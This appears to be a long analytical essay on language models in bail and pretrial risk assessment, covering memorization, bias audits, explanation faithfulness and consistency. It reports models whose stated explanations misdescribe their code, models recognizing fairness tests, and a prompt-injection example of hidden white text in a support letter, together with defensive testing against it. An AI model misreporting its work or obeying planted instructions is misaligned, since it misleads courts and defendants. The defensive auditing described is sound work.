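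General knowledge is more useful where a county has no past cases to estimate weights from. In the income experiment, most of the language models ranked people better than a logistic regression trained on 1.5 million examples, without being given any examples themselves. XGBoost, trained on the same 1.5 million, ranked people better still. A small county might therefore get a reasonable ranking from a language model before it could build its own tool. But it could also adopt the PSA for free, and it would need local outcomes to check the calibration of either.

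Predictions can improve more with additional information than with a better reading of the same nine facts. In *Computational Clinical Judgment* (Laqueur and Copus, 2026), GPT-5 predicted rearrest better than a statistical model did, but GPT-5 had full transcripts of parole hearings.

### When a model has already seen the answers

If a new language model scored far above COMPAS on the Broward file, it might be reproducing outcomes from its training text instead of predicting them. The file, which lists who had a new arrest, has been public since 2016, and training text can include such files and the many papers about them.

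Bordt (2024) found in *Elephants Never Forget* that language models had memorized many other popular public tables word for word. The models also performed better on tables from their training data than on tables released afterward.

A model can benefit from having seen a table even if it cannot recite it. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, hid some of the values in a row and asked a model to choose the true ones from five options. In another version, the model had to pick the real row from a set that included four altered copies. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They found evidence of earlier exposure in four of eight public tables, some of which older tests based on recitation had missed.

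The eight tables did not include COMPAS data, and 20% is easy to beat. A model might do so by relying on common combinations of facts, without having seen the particular table. The researchers therefore also compared the models with guesses based on how often each value appears, and they treat beating those guesses as stronger evidence.

Most research on language models and tables includes no such checks, according to *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026). In the Broward experiment, the models probably didn't benefit much from recalling individual outcomes, because models that remembered who was rearrested should have done far better than COMPAS. The models tested may still have learned general patterns from published analyses of the file, such as the importance of age and prior convictions. A county can avoid most of this uncertainty by testing a model on its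 own recent cases, whose outcomes nobody has published.

### Language models that write the tool

A county could also ask a language model to write the computer program that builds a risk tool from past cases. The finished tool would be an ordinary formula that gives the same score for the same facts, and auditors could test it like any other tool. The language model's mistakes would matter mainly if they affected what the program predicts or which cases it learns from.

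*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested how well models make that choice by asking 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction programs for child welfare, health care and job training. In each field, past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes.

In the child-welfare task, for example, hotline workers decide which reports about children to investigate, so they need to know how likely another report is if they do nothing. But the records include children whose families were investigated and may have received help. A program trained on all the records will rate the children protected by that help as low risk, and workers who trust it may then leave similar children without help.

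Bail data have the same problem, because people in jail rarely miss court. A program that counted detained people as successes would underestimate risk most for the kinds of defendants judges usually jail.

Zhang and Coston varied how much guidance the requests contained, sent each request to each model 30 times, and collected 9,240 responses. They tested six models in August 2026 and five newer ones in September, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows how often the program was designed to predict the outcome without intervention. "With context" means the request explained in ordinary language how past decisions affected outcomes and how people would use the predictions, but didn't name the exact quantity to predict.

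| | August models, no guidance | September models, no guidance | August models, with context | September models, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 51% | 100% |
| Health care | 0% | 2% | 57% | 99% |
| Job training | 20% | 78% | 51% | 99% |

When the request spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, both sets of models succeeded at least 99% of the time. The older models could evidently write the right program but often did not choose it without those instructions. The newer models usually chose it when given only a plain description of the setting. Without that description, even the newest models differed greatly. In child welfare, Opus 5.5 chose a suitable procedure in 24 of 30 attempts and Fable 5.1 in 7.

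The high rate for job training may not reflect general skill. The data come from a famous study in research on cause and effect, so the models may have learned from papers that discuss this exact problem. Zhang and Coston renamed the variables and slightly changed the numbers to make the health and job-training data harder to recognize, but the models still named the source in some responses.

The models' explanations did not reliably reflect what their code did. When given no guidance, the newer models mentioned in 57% of their child-welfare responses that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but did not account for this in the code. Most of these responses did warn that the program did not predict what the risk would be without intervention. A more serious fault was claiming that the program predicted the right thing when it did not, or describing the code incorrectly. The older models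 did this in about 8% of responses to requests that included context, and the newer ones almost never did.

Another language model graded the responses, though its grades matched one researcher's on the main question in 104 of the 105 responses checked from the newer models. Nobody ran the programs, and none of the tasks involved bail.

Bail would also be harder because the records are usually incomplete. The study accepted a program that learned only from people who had received no intervention. For bail, those people would be released defendants, and using such a program would again mean assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded facts. Unlike Imai and colleagues in Utah, a county that gives a language model a spreadsheet of past cases usually cannot include everything the judges saw.

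The models seldom mentioned this weakness. When told to use only cases without intervention, the older models stated an assumption behind the method in 2.4% of the suitable programs, and the newer ones in 21%. An inexperienced analyst could therefore receive a working program that passed Zhang and Coston's test without learning that its predictions might be wrong for detained people.

Experienced analysts may not catch such problems either. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favor. Zhang and Coston recommend that analysts specify the target, the training cases and the assumptions in the request, then check the code to see which cases it uses. For a bail tool, the request should ask for the chance of failure if the person is released, and someone who knows the local courts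 should judge whether released defendants are a fair guide to the people in jail.

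## Language models that read the case file and give reasons

A risk tool leaves out most of a defendant's case file. The file contains the arresting officer's account of the alleged offense. It may also contain a pretrial officer's notes on where the defendant lives and works, and the defense lawyer may add a letter from an employer or a drug treatment program. A formula can't use a letter until someone turns it into a number, but a language model can read the text and write a paragraph giving reasons for its estimate.

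### What the text could add or distort

The PSA gives Daniel, the 22-year-old charged with theft, two points for the hearing he missed eight months ago, whatever the reason. Suppose his file shows that he went to the wrong courthouse, and that a treatment program has a bed for him next week. Both facts could reasonably lower the estimated chance that he will miss court again. A note that he threatened a shop assistant could raise the estimated chance of violence. Such details seem to help some judges. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the judges who beat the algorithm made better use of facts it did not use, including aggravating factors in the pretrial officer's report.

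The weaker judges there read too much into out-of-state addresses. A language model could make the same mistake with any vivid detail, and the police account, written to justify an arrest, is full of them. If the officer writes that Daniel "became evasive" about his address, a reader may think he was planning to flee, when he was embarrassed to be sleeping on his sister's sofa. In San Francisco, researchers could delete unproven charges and rerun the PSA to see what difference the charges made. An auditor can't remove the slant from a police account as easily, because it may affect every sentence.

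The clearest measured gain from text comes from a setting quite unlike a bail court. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (Nath, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studies locked, minimum-security treatment facilities in a Midwestern state, where residents write short notes praising or correcting one another as part of their therapy. The researchers had about 206,000 notes and knew who had gone back to prison within three years (22% of the women and 25% of the men). They used BERT, a small early language model, to convert the notes each person sent and received into lists of numbers, then trained statistical models to predict return to prison from those numbers.

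Facts recorded before entry gave an AUC only slightly above 0.5, and adding the notes raised it to between 0.70 and 0.72. But the starting point was unusually low, since pretrial tools reach 0.64 to 0.73 without any text. The notes also recorded people's daily behavior, including when they broke the rules, over an average stay of about four months, whereas a bail file is a day or two old. There were roughly 125 notes per woman and 50 per man. Nath and colleagues also found that residents influenced one another's language, so a score built from the notes might depend partly on who else was living in the unit.

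### GPT-5 and the parole transcripts

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces the evidence comparing formulas with expert judgment from parole studies in the 1920s, through the work of the psychologist Paul Meehl, to modern reviews. It finds that the evidence supports Meehl's view that statistical methods predict better than expert judgment. But a formula needs facts in a fixed format and can't use a rare detail that appears in only one case.

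Parole hearings contain many such details, but until recently computers had trouble with transcripts that long. According to Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, the transcripts average 10,000 words, while most language models of the GPT-3 period had worked on passages of 500 to 1,000 words. Researchers had to extract particular facts first, as *Project recon* did with 35,105 California hearings held between 2007 and 2019. Current models can read a whole transcript at once.

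Laqueur and Copus asked seven language models to assess the risk of rearrest from 113 parole hearing transcripts. They compared the predictions with those of a machine-learning model trained on 4,000 past cases, each described by 91 facts from official records. GPT-5's predictions were better than that model's, even though GPT-5 had no task-specific training on arrest outcomes.

The rival model's description closely matches that of a model the same researchers built for New York State in Laqueur and Copus (2022), *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*. That model combined several statistical methods and was trained on data from 4,168 men released on parole between 2012 and 2015. Its AUC was 0.79 for any arrest within three years and 0.72 for a violent felony arrest. If it was the same model, GPT-5 outperformed a strong model.

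However, a test on 113 people can't measure accuracy precisely. Suppose 25 of them had a new arrest and a model's AUC was 0.70. Pairing each of those 25 with each of the other 88 gives 2,200 comparisons, but each person with a new arrest appears in 88 of them, so a few unusual people can shift the result. The standard error would be about 0.06, and the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.82. With 40 new arrests, the standard error would still be about 0.05.

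Because the models scored the same people, the gap between two of them can be measured more precisely than if each had scored different people. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap would again be about 0.06, so one model would have to lead by about 0.12 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Reliably detecting a lead of 0.05 would take roughly 1,400 transcripts. Testing seven models also makes it more likely that one scores well by chance. On the same assumptions, if all seven were equally good, the top scorer's measured AUC would be about 0.06 above its true AUC, on average.

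The experiment is therefore good evidence that a general-purpose language model can compete with a purpose-built formula when given a long transcript, but weaker evidence that the model is better.

### From parole to bail

A parole applicant has been convicted, has often spent years in prison, and talks to the board about the crime, their conduct since then and their plans. The men in the New York data were about 41 years old on average. A bail defendant has not been convicted in the current case and may have only a minute to speak. Defense lawyers usually tell clients not to discuss the charge, because prosecutors can use what they say. A transcript of a bail hearing would therefore contain little about the defendant.

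GPT-5's ability to find useful information in long documents should carry over to bail, but the benefit may be smaller because the documents are often short. In Utah, the judge's file had a paragraph or two from the arresting officer. The parole experiment also did not cover missed court dates, which bail judges must also predict.

Most people who are denied parole eventually leave prison anyway, so researchers can check predictions about them against their later arrests. Laqueur and Copus (2022) followed 6,784 men who left prison at the end of their sentences after the board refused them parole. The statistical model predicted their overall arrest rate accurately but slightly underestimated their violent arrests. Researchers can't check bail predictions this way for people jailed until trial, because the period the judge was worried about ends while they are still in jail.

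The 2022 study also shows that a hearing may do little to help people predict risk. The board's decisions were only weakly related to predicted risk, and the researchers estimated that it could have released more than twice as many people without raising the arrest rate. The board had heard everything in the transcripts, but it may have missed the information about risk or cared more about punishing the original crime, which New York law allows. A language model that reads the same material could also put punishment ahead of risk, unless the prompt asks only about future conduct.

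### Whether the stated reasons explain the prediction

Laqueur and Copus found that GPT-5's written justifications did not reliably explain its predictions. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the answer. An unfaithful explanation can still sound sensible, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any estimate.

One way to test faithfulness is to change the file. Suppose a model puts Daniel's risk of missing court at 60% and gives his recent missed hearing as the reason. The tester deletes that hearing and asks again. If the estimate only falls to 58%, the missed hearing had little effect on it. If deleting the officer's remark about Daniel's evasiveness lowers the estimate to 40%, the remark had a much larger effect, even though the model never mentioned it.

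Daniel's lawyer would see only the stated reason. The lawyer might spend the whole hearing proving that Daniel went to the wrong courthouse, while the remark that raised his risk went unchallenged. The PSA avoids this problem because its score is the sum of nine listed answers, and anyone can leave one out and recalculate it. A model that reads free text has no such list. Asking the model to reason before it answers allows the reasons to affect the answer but does not guarantee that they will. The Llama 3 experiment in Dane County did not ask for reasoning first.

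A reason can also be faithful to how the model made its prediction and still be wrong. In the sentencing study in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, GPT-4o mini tended to cite past arrests and convictions when explaining who was most likely to reoffend, but criminal history did not predict reoffending in those data. A judge would probably have accepted the explanation, because criminal history does predict reoffending in most places.

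Explanations may not help the people who read them either. DHInsights, a healthcare publication, describes a study in which clinicians made diagnoses with help from AI. Accuracy improved by 25.8% when they saw only the AI's prediction and by 17.7% when they also saw a written explanation. The difference was not statistically significant, so the study shows neither harm nor benefit from adding explanations. The clinicians did resist explanations that conflicted with their own judgment, but a bail judge with two minutes per case may have less opportunity to do that.

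### Rules and sympathetic facts

Judges' written reasons can also leave out what influenced their decisions. In an experiment, Spamann and Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to each decide a simulated appeal by a military commander convicted of aiding war crimes. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove that the commander's help was "specifically directed" at the crimes. They gave some judges a precedent that required this proof, which favored overturning the conviction, and gave others a precedent that did not. They also varied whether the defendant was a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation or a Serb who publicly ridiculed the court.

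The judges were more likely to rule for the sympathetic defendant, even though his character was legally irrelevant to the appeal, and on average they discounted the precedent. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o the same materials. It followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic details, much as law students had done in an earlier version of the experiment. Tests of many other language models produced largely similar results.

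Posner and Saran do not conclude that GPT-4o was the better judge. Some legal scholars think a judge should apply the rule whatever the outcome, while others think experience teaches judges when a rule leads to a bad outcome. The finding is still encouraging for a court that wants a model to stick to the law, and it suggests that a model might ignore a sad story irrelevant to the legal question.

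Bail is a harder test because the same fact can be both sympathetic and relevant. A sick parent who depends on the defendant may arouse pity, but is also a tie to the area, and federal law requires judges to consider a defendant's history and characteristics. A model that ignored such facts because they were sympathetic would be discarding evidence. The war crimes experiment can't show whether GPT-4o would distinguish relevant sympathetic facts from irrelevant ones, since sympathy was always irrelevant in that case. Bail decisions also usually can't be settled by precedent alone. A precedent may establish what a judge should consider without settling whether a 20% chance of a missed hearing justifies jail.

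A small study suggests that language models may give too little weight to recent improvement. In *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, Farber (2025) had three criminologists and three language models rate ten invented offenders from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk). The models were the versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini available in September 2024. Their average rating was 3.4, compared with 2.8 for the criminologists, and they agreed with one another more closely. The models emphasized offenders' histories and often recommended closer supervision, while the criminologists paid more attention to recent changes in behavior and the prospects for rehabilitation.

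The people were invented, so there are no outcomes to show which ratings were right. The models' agreement is not evidence of accuracy, since they learned from similar text and could share the same mistake. But their harsher ratings are consistent with results from real cases in Dane and Broward counties, where language models were too strict.

### Predicting the judge's order

Much of the research on language models and bail tries to predict what a judge decided, not what the defendant did later. Steging and Zbiegień describe two ways researchers have predicted bail outcomes in India. One is to train a language model further on legal cases, and the other is to have a model search a collection of documents for relevant material before it answers. *Judging by Appearances?* (2025) audits bail predictions by models that accept images as well as text.

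A model can match every bail order and still be poor at predicting conduct. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants would miss court if released. The judge refuses bail to 40 people, including 10 of those 20, and Model X copies the judge exactly. Model Y refuses bail to 20 people. Twelve of them would have missed court, and the judge also refused 13 of the 20.

| | Matches the judge's order | Right about court attendance |
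|---|---|---|
| Model X | 100% | 60% |
| Model Y | 66% | 84% |

A test against court orders would rank Model X first, even though it repeats all 30 of the judge's needless refusals. In a real court, the values in the last column would be unknown. Court orders are complete and easy to collect, so it is tempting to test against them instead.

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to imitate New York City's judges, and it did better than the judges, so learning from judges can be useful. But such a model also learns any mistake that most judges share.

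The text can also make the task easier than it would be in practice. When researchers take the facts of a case from the judge's order, they are using facts that the judge selected and worded after making the decision. A judge refusing bail may dwell on the accusation, while one granting it may begin with the accused person's clean record. A model can pick up these habits and guess the result from them, but it couldn't do this before the hearing, when the order hasn't been written.

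The pilot study *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (January 2026) also uses human decisions as the standard, comparing parole recommendations by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with judges' decisions in 150 cases involving sexual, drug-related and violent offenses. The comparison can show whether a model is stricter or more lenient than the judges, but not which of them was right about the risk. The study also has few cases for each kind of crime. If 50 of the 150 were drug cases and a model agreed with the judge in 80% of those, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way.

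Predicting the usual decision makes more sense when the aim is to find unusual ones. Researchers in California want to build a tool that extracts the main factors from parole transcripts and flags decisions that seem inconsistent with the board's normal practice, so that someone can reconsider a refusal. The tool would not have to predict anyone's behavior. According to a lawsuit reported by Johnson (2025) in *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability*, the state's corrections department blocked the researchers' request for records on race and ethnicity.

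### Summaries and record checks

A court could also limit a language model to paperwork. Chohlas-Wood (2026) points out in *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform* that reforms require overworked staff to examine cases more closely and consider more alternatives, and that New York City can't afford to hire enough people to do this by hand. Pretrial staff face the same problem when they have a few hours to check records from several courts.

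If a court had dismissed Daniel's pending drug charge but the database still listed it as pending, his PSA scores would be 5 and 5 when they should be 4 and 3. A model checking his record could search the court's documents, find the dismissal and show it to a clerk, who could confirm it in a minute. It could also look for a past missed hearing that never led to a warrant, or a conviction that belongs to someone with a similar name.

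These answers are much easier to verify than a prediction about a person in jail. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, writing about AI in law generally, observe that the tasks hardest to evaluate also tend to be those that would change the profession most. They argue that evaluations of consequential legal uses provide too little evidence of how well AI works in real settings. By that reasoning, a county would learn more from testing a language model on record checks than on release recommendations, even though the possible benefit is smaller.

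If a model filled in the PSA's nine answers and got each one right 98% of the time, with independent errors, about one defendant in six would have at least one wrong answer. Using the model to check answers that staff have already entered is safer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 assessments contain a mistake, and the model flags 45 of them along with 38 correct assessments. Nearly half the flags are false alarms, but a clerk can check each one in a few minutes, whereas a false alarm from the PSA's violence flag can keep a defendant in jail for weeks.

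Published error rates for language models on legal work are a poor guide to how often a current model would make mistakes on a bail file. Posner and Saran cite 2024 research in which language models gave false or nonsensical answers to between 58% and 88% of legal queries. Those models are now old, and a model given the relevant documents should be less likely to invent an answer. A county would have to measure the error rate itself by having staff compare a random sample of the model's work with the original records. Even if they checked 300 files and found no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

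Summaries need a stricter check than single facts. A clerk can catch an invented conviction by looking for the page it came from, but can't use page references to notice that the model left out a letter from the defendant's treatment program. To measure omissions, someone has to read whole files before seeing the summaries, then compare them. What a summary includes can also sway a judge as much as an open recommendation.

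Psychiatrists who write reports for courts must also decide how much of the work to give to a language model. Hudon, a researcher in Montreal, accepts that language models can reduce paperwork under clinical supervision, but stresses that a forensic report, unlike routine medical notes, is expert evidence. On that view, a model can help with the documentation, but the expert should write the conclusions.

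*For those with criminal records, AI is breaking down barriers to employment* (Hsu, 2026) describes Rasa Legal, a startup whose app uses AI to help eligible people seal or expunge their criminal records. The app is meant to help them find work, but a cleared record could also affect a later bail decision. If Daniel had expunged his shoplifting conviction before the theft arrest, and it no longer appeared in the records that pretrial staff search, both of his PSA scores would have been 4 instead of 5.

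## Testing language models for bias and inconsistency in release decisions

An auditor could test the PSA on every possible set of answers, because its nine answers combine in at most 1,728 ways. Nobody can do that with a language model that reads case files, since no two files are alike. The auditor also can't hide race from the model by deleting one field, because a name, an address, a way of speaking or a remark by the arresting officer may reveal it. Rewording the question can change the answer, and so can a new version of the model, which the vendor may release at any time.

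Auditors have borrowed a method from economists, who test employers for bias by sending out identical applications under different names and comparing the replies.

### The matched-pair test

To test a model on Daniel's file, an auditor makes two copies that differ only in the name, using one name typical of white men and one typical of Black men. The auditor submits each copy in a separate session so that one can't affect the answer to the other. If the answers differ for one pair, the name may not be the cause, because a model can give different answers to the same file. The auditor therefore repeats the test with many files. The table shows invented results for 1,000 files.

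| | White-named copy: detain | White-named copy: release |
|---|---|---|
| Black-named copy: detain | 250 | 40 |
| Black-named copy: release | 20 | 690 |

The model recommends detention for 29% of the Black-named copies and 27% of the white-named copies, a gap of 2 percentage points. All the evidence about the name's effect comes from the 60 pairs in which the two copies received different recommendations. If the name had no effect, those pairs should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur in only about 1% of tests.

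An auditor can work out in advance how many files a test needs:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × *D* / *g*²

Here *D* is the share of pairs with different answers and *g* is the gap to detect. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If 6% of pairs differ, detecting a 2-point gap takes 7.85 × 0.06 / 0.0004, or about 1,180 files. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of résumé screening, found a similar share, 5.8%, for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For a less consistent model, with different answers in 15% of pairs, the auditor would need about 2,900 files. Without pairing, the auditor would need about 7,900 files for each race.

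The auditor must use different case files, because submitting one file under 500 pairs of names associated with different races gives a precise result for that file but reveals little about others. The auditor should also submit some identical copies to see how often the model's answer changes when the input doesn't. Such random changes increase the number of pairs with differing answers, but they should not favor one race.

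A defendant's neighborhood is harder to vary in a test than a name. A different address may suggest a different race, but it may also mean a longer trip to court, which is a legitimate reason to expect more missed hearings. The auditor needs two neighborhoods that differ in racial makeup but are about equally far from the courthouse.

### What matched files miss

A model can treat matched files identically and still make more mistakes about one group. Suppose a model ignores names and recommends detention only for defendants with a pending charge, and for all of them. Suppose also that, among people who would stay out of trouble if released, 40% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants have a pending charge, perhaps because police patrol their neighborhoods differently. The matched-pair gap is then zero, but the false positive rate is 40% for Black defendants and 20% for white defendants.

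*LLMs on Trial* (2025), which changes single facts in real judicial documents, distinguishes bias from "imbalanced inaccuracy". A model that recommends sentences a year too long for men and a year too short for women is biased, but equally inaccurate for both. A court therefore has to compare error rates between groups as well as test the model on matched files.

A model can also perform equally badly for every group. *Judging by Appearances?* compared image-reading models' bail predictions for Black and white men and women. All but one of the models were right less than half the time. In every group, they denied bail to a large majority of the people who should have received it under the study's standard. The models reported high confidence in about 68% of those wrongful denials.

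### Stated race and names

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic ran an early audit of the company's Claude 2.0, published as *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*. They tested the model on 70 questions, such as whether to grant parole or approve a mortgage, and filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 prompts.

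Claude 2.0 was more likely to give a favorable answer for women, non-binary people and all non-white groups than for white men, and less likely to give one for people over 60. When only a name indicated race, the gaps were much smaller, and the gap for Black people was not statistically significant. Rewriting the prompts changed the size of the gaps but not their direction. Emotional language widened the gaps, and a formal list of facts narrowed them. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal removed most of the effect.

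Only 135 of the prompts concerned parole, so the study is weak evidence about parole decisions. The people were invented and the questions had no correct answers, so the researchers could not compare error rates. Tamkin and colleagues say that a good result on their test would not justify using a model for such decisions.

Later hiring audits are mostly consistent with these findings about race. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested 14 models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, selected applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with Black names. No model released from July 2024 onward significantly favored white names, and some favored Black names. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found 21 racial or ethnic biases across six models and three tasks. All 21 favored the minority group, and the models mentioned none of them in their stated reasons.

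One likely cause is alignment training, the later stage in which developers train a model to be helpful and avoid harm. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that this training shifted hiring decisions toward Black and female candidates and against disabled ones. Pretrial files may mention a mental illness or physical disability, and a bail audit that tested only race would miss the effect on disabled people.

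The most recent of these audits found almost no effect of names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medicine to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After correcting for multiple comparisons, they found no significant gap in any of their 36 planned tests. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the racial gap was 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error that included zero.

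They also checked whether their method could find a bias if one existed. When they altered the models' rankings to create a large gap, the method measured it accurately, but it could not reliably detect very small gaps. A court should run the same check on its own test, because a finding of "no bias" means little if the test would have missed a real bias.

Their audit also shows that a model can recognize a test. When asked to rank four applications that were identical except for the names, the model ranked them all equal. When asked afterward what such requests were for, models said a fairness or bias test about 89% of the time. That fell to 2% when the researchers mixed the identical applications with others of different quality. The study could not show whether recognizing a test changed the results, but a court can reduce the risk by using ordinary case files and submitting them one at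 a time.

### Dialect

A model that treats names equally may still react to the way a defendant speaks or writes. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models with texts in African American English and Standard American English, using prompts that never mentioned race. One set paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with Standard American English versions of the same meaning. For example, "they be feelin too real" became "they feel too real".

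In one experiment, the researchers told the models that a person was accused of an unspecified crime and gave them one of these texts as the only evidence. In another, they said the person had committed first-degree murder and asked the models to choose a sentence of life imprisonment or death.

| | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convict | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Death sentence | 27.7% | 22.8% |

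Tests with Appalachian English and misspelled text suggested that the models' prejudice against African American English was not simply a reaction to nonstandard English. Larger models understood African American English better but showed more prejudice against it. Training with human feedback made the models more positive when asked directly about African Americans, but had no clear effect on the prejudice against the dialect.

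The percentages are a poor estimate of what would happen in a bail case. A tweet about a bad dream is no evidence of a crime, so the models had little besides dialect to base a decision on. The charge and criminal record in a real file would probably reduce the influence of dialect. The models are also old. The newest was a 2023 version of GPT-4.

Newer models still make the same associations, however. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 and a small OpenAI model on the same paired tweets. The models rated the African American English versions as less intelligent, less polite and more aggressive. The difference generally grew when the models saw both versions together. A judge usually considers one defendant at a time, but a county choosing whom to release from a crowded jail might ask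 a model to rank people.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found a similar prejudice in all ten open models they tested on descriptions of tenants, neighbors and roommates. The study measured the probabilities the models assigned to adjectives rather than the models' decisions, so it cannot show how many people a model would reject.

Part of the problem may come from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often scored standard English higher than African American English. Training with those scores could reinforce the prejudice.

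In a bail file, dialect could appear in a quoted statement to police, a text message or a letter from a relative. An auditor can test its effect by having fluent speakers rewrite those passages in a different dialect without changing the meaning. The official record may already contain mistakes. Abdullah and Orji cite research showing that court transcribers misrecorded testimony in African American English often enough to distort the record.

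No published audit appears to have tested both names and dialect on bail decisions with a leading 2026 model. Existing evidence suggests that the old penalty for Black names has mostly disappeared or reversed, but that the penalty for dialect persists in at least some newer models. These effects could help one Black defendant and harm another, so they would not cancel out fairly.

### A lean toward prosecution

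In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) looked for racial bias in memos GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote about whether to prosecute. They used 20 real police reports on shoplifting and drug offenses from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City. For each report they made 15 versions with a Black man's name and 15 with a white man's, and stated the man's race. The model wrote 30 memos on each version and scored the case for prosecution. Across four prompts, and including copies with planted legal flaws, the experiment produced more than 140,000 memos.

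On a 100-point scale, scores for white suspects averaged about half a point higher, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers estimate that they could have detected a gap of about 0.9 to 2.5 points. That estimate treats the roughly 600 named versions as separate cases, but they came from only 20 reports, so the result may not hold for other kinds of cases.

The model leaned strongly toward prosecution. Its average score for nearly every version was above 50, the point at which it favored filing charges. The planted flaws ranged from small inconsistencies to unconstitutional police conduct or evidence that the suspect had not committed the crime. With a detailed prompt from a defense lawyer, minor and moderate flaws lowered the score by only about 4 to 6 points, while severe flaws lowered it by 35.

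The evidence for a general bias toward prosecution is weaker than these scores suggest. The defense prompts asked what the prosecutor was likely to do, so a high score could be an accurate forecast. The researchers also couldn't compare the scores with real prosecutors' decisions on the same reports. The flawed copies are better evidence, because some of the model's answers to them made little sense under any prompt. In one memo, the model predicted that prosecutors would pursue a drug case, even though the same memo included the fact that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine.

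GPT-3.5 Turbo is far behind current models, which may detect such problems much more often. The method is still useful for bail, where the strength of the evidence can affect the decision. A court can weaken the evidence in a file and check whether the model's recommendation changes as much as it should. A matched-pair test of names would miss a failure to adjust, because both copies of the file would receive the same harsh recommendation.

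### When the same defendant gets different answers

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 500 hard questions from real cases about which party should win. Each model sometimes picked a different winner when given the identical question again, even with the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, set to zero. That setting makes answers more consistent but does not guarantee identical ones.

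Suppose a model recommends detaining a defendant in 70% of runs. If a court ran it once, there would be a 30% chance that it recommended release. The majority recommendation from 11 runs would be detention about 92% of the time, but reporting only the majority would hide how divided the answers were. A court that uses several runs should tell the judge how they split.

The order of the evidence can also affect a model's judgment. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each had a passage suggesting guilt and a passage suggesting innocence. Swapping their order changed GPT-4o's ratings of guilt more than it changed GPT-5.2's. Asking for a rating after the first passage also affected the final rating. Prompts that called for legal expertise or careful thought did not reliably fix either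 problem.

People make similar mistakes. In the earlier study that supplied the cases, participants, including judges and lawyers, gave higher ratings of guilt when the incriminating evidence came last. A court should therefore compare the model's inconsistency with that of its own judges. It can also arrange every file in the same order, which makes any effect of the order the same for everyone but doesn't remove it.

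Rewording prompts may matter less for current models. Vohra and Ravikiran found that two rewordings of their hiring prompts had no measurable effect on the racial comparison. An apparent large effect disappeared once they noticed that the Black-named and white-named groups had received different applications. A county could easily make the same mistake by testing one wording on Monday's cases and another on Tuesday's.

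Changing the role in the prompt can have a larger effect. In the prosecution experiment, a prosecutor's prompt produced scores about 4 to 7 points higher than a defense lawyer's. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) had 20 models play jurors with different political views, producing 432,000 decisions. The assigned views strongly affected how severe the verdicts were, and an emotional statement by the defendant could make the outcome worse. An auditor should therefore test the exact role that the court's prompt assigns and see how the answer changes when either lawyer rewrites the same facts.

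Someone could also hide instructions to the model in a document, which is called prompt injection. For example, a letter supporting Daniel might include an instruction to recommend release, written in white on a white page so that a clerk would not see it. Auditors can plant such instructions in test files, including some that call for detention, and compare the model's answers with those for clean copies. Passing 300 such tests does not put a reliable limit on the risk, because an attacker can keep trying until an instruction works. The court also needs software that removes hidden text and a rule that the model's advice never takes effect without human review.

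A vendor's update can invalidate all these test results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reports a 2.12-point gap in favor of white names in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 0.61-point gap in favor of Black names in GPT-4o mini, and almost no gap in GPT-5.4 mini. A court should use a dated version that the vendor agrees not to alter, or run its own copy of an open model. Before adopting any update, it should submit a fixed set of files to both versions and count how many answers change, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall rate, as they did in Dane County.

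### Tests before a trial

The Council on Criminal Justice, a US policy organization, published a framework in March 2026 for agencies considering AI. Roberts (2026), in *Critical Case Studies*, introduces three examples of applying it, to police reports, public defenders and prison classification. None covers bail, but the first is relevant because police departments have begun using AI to draft incident reports. A model used to advise on bail may therefore be given an incident report drafted by another model.

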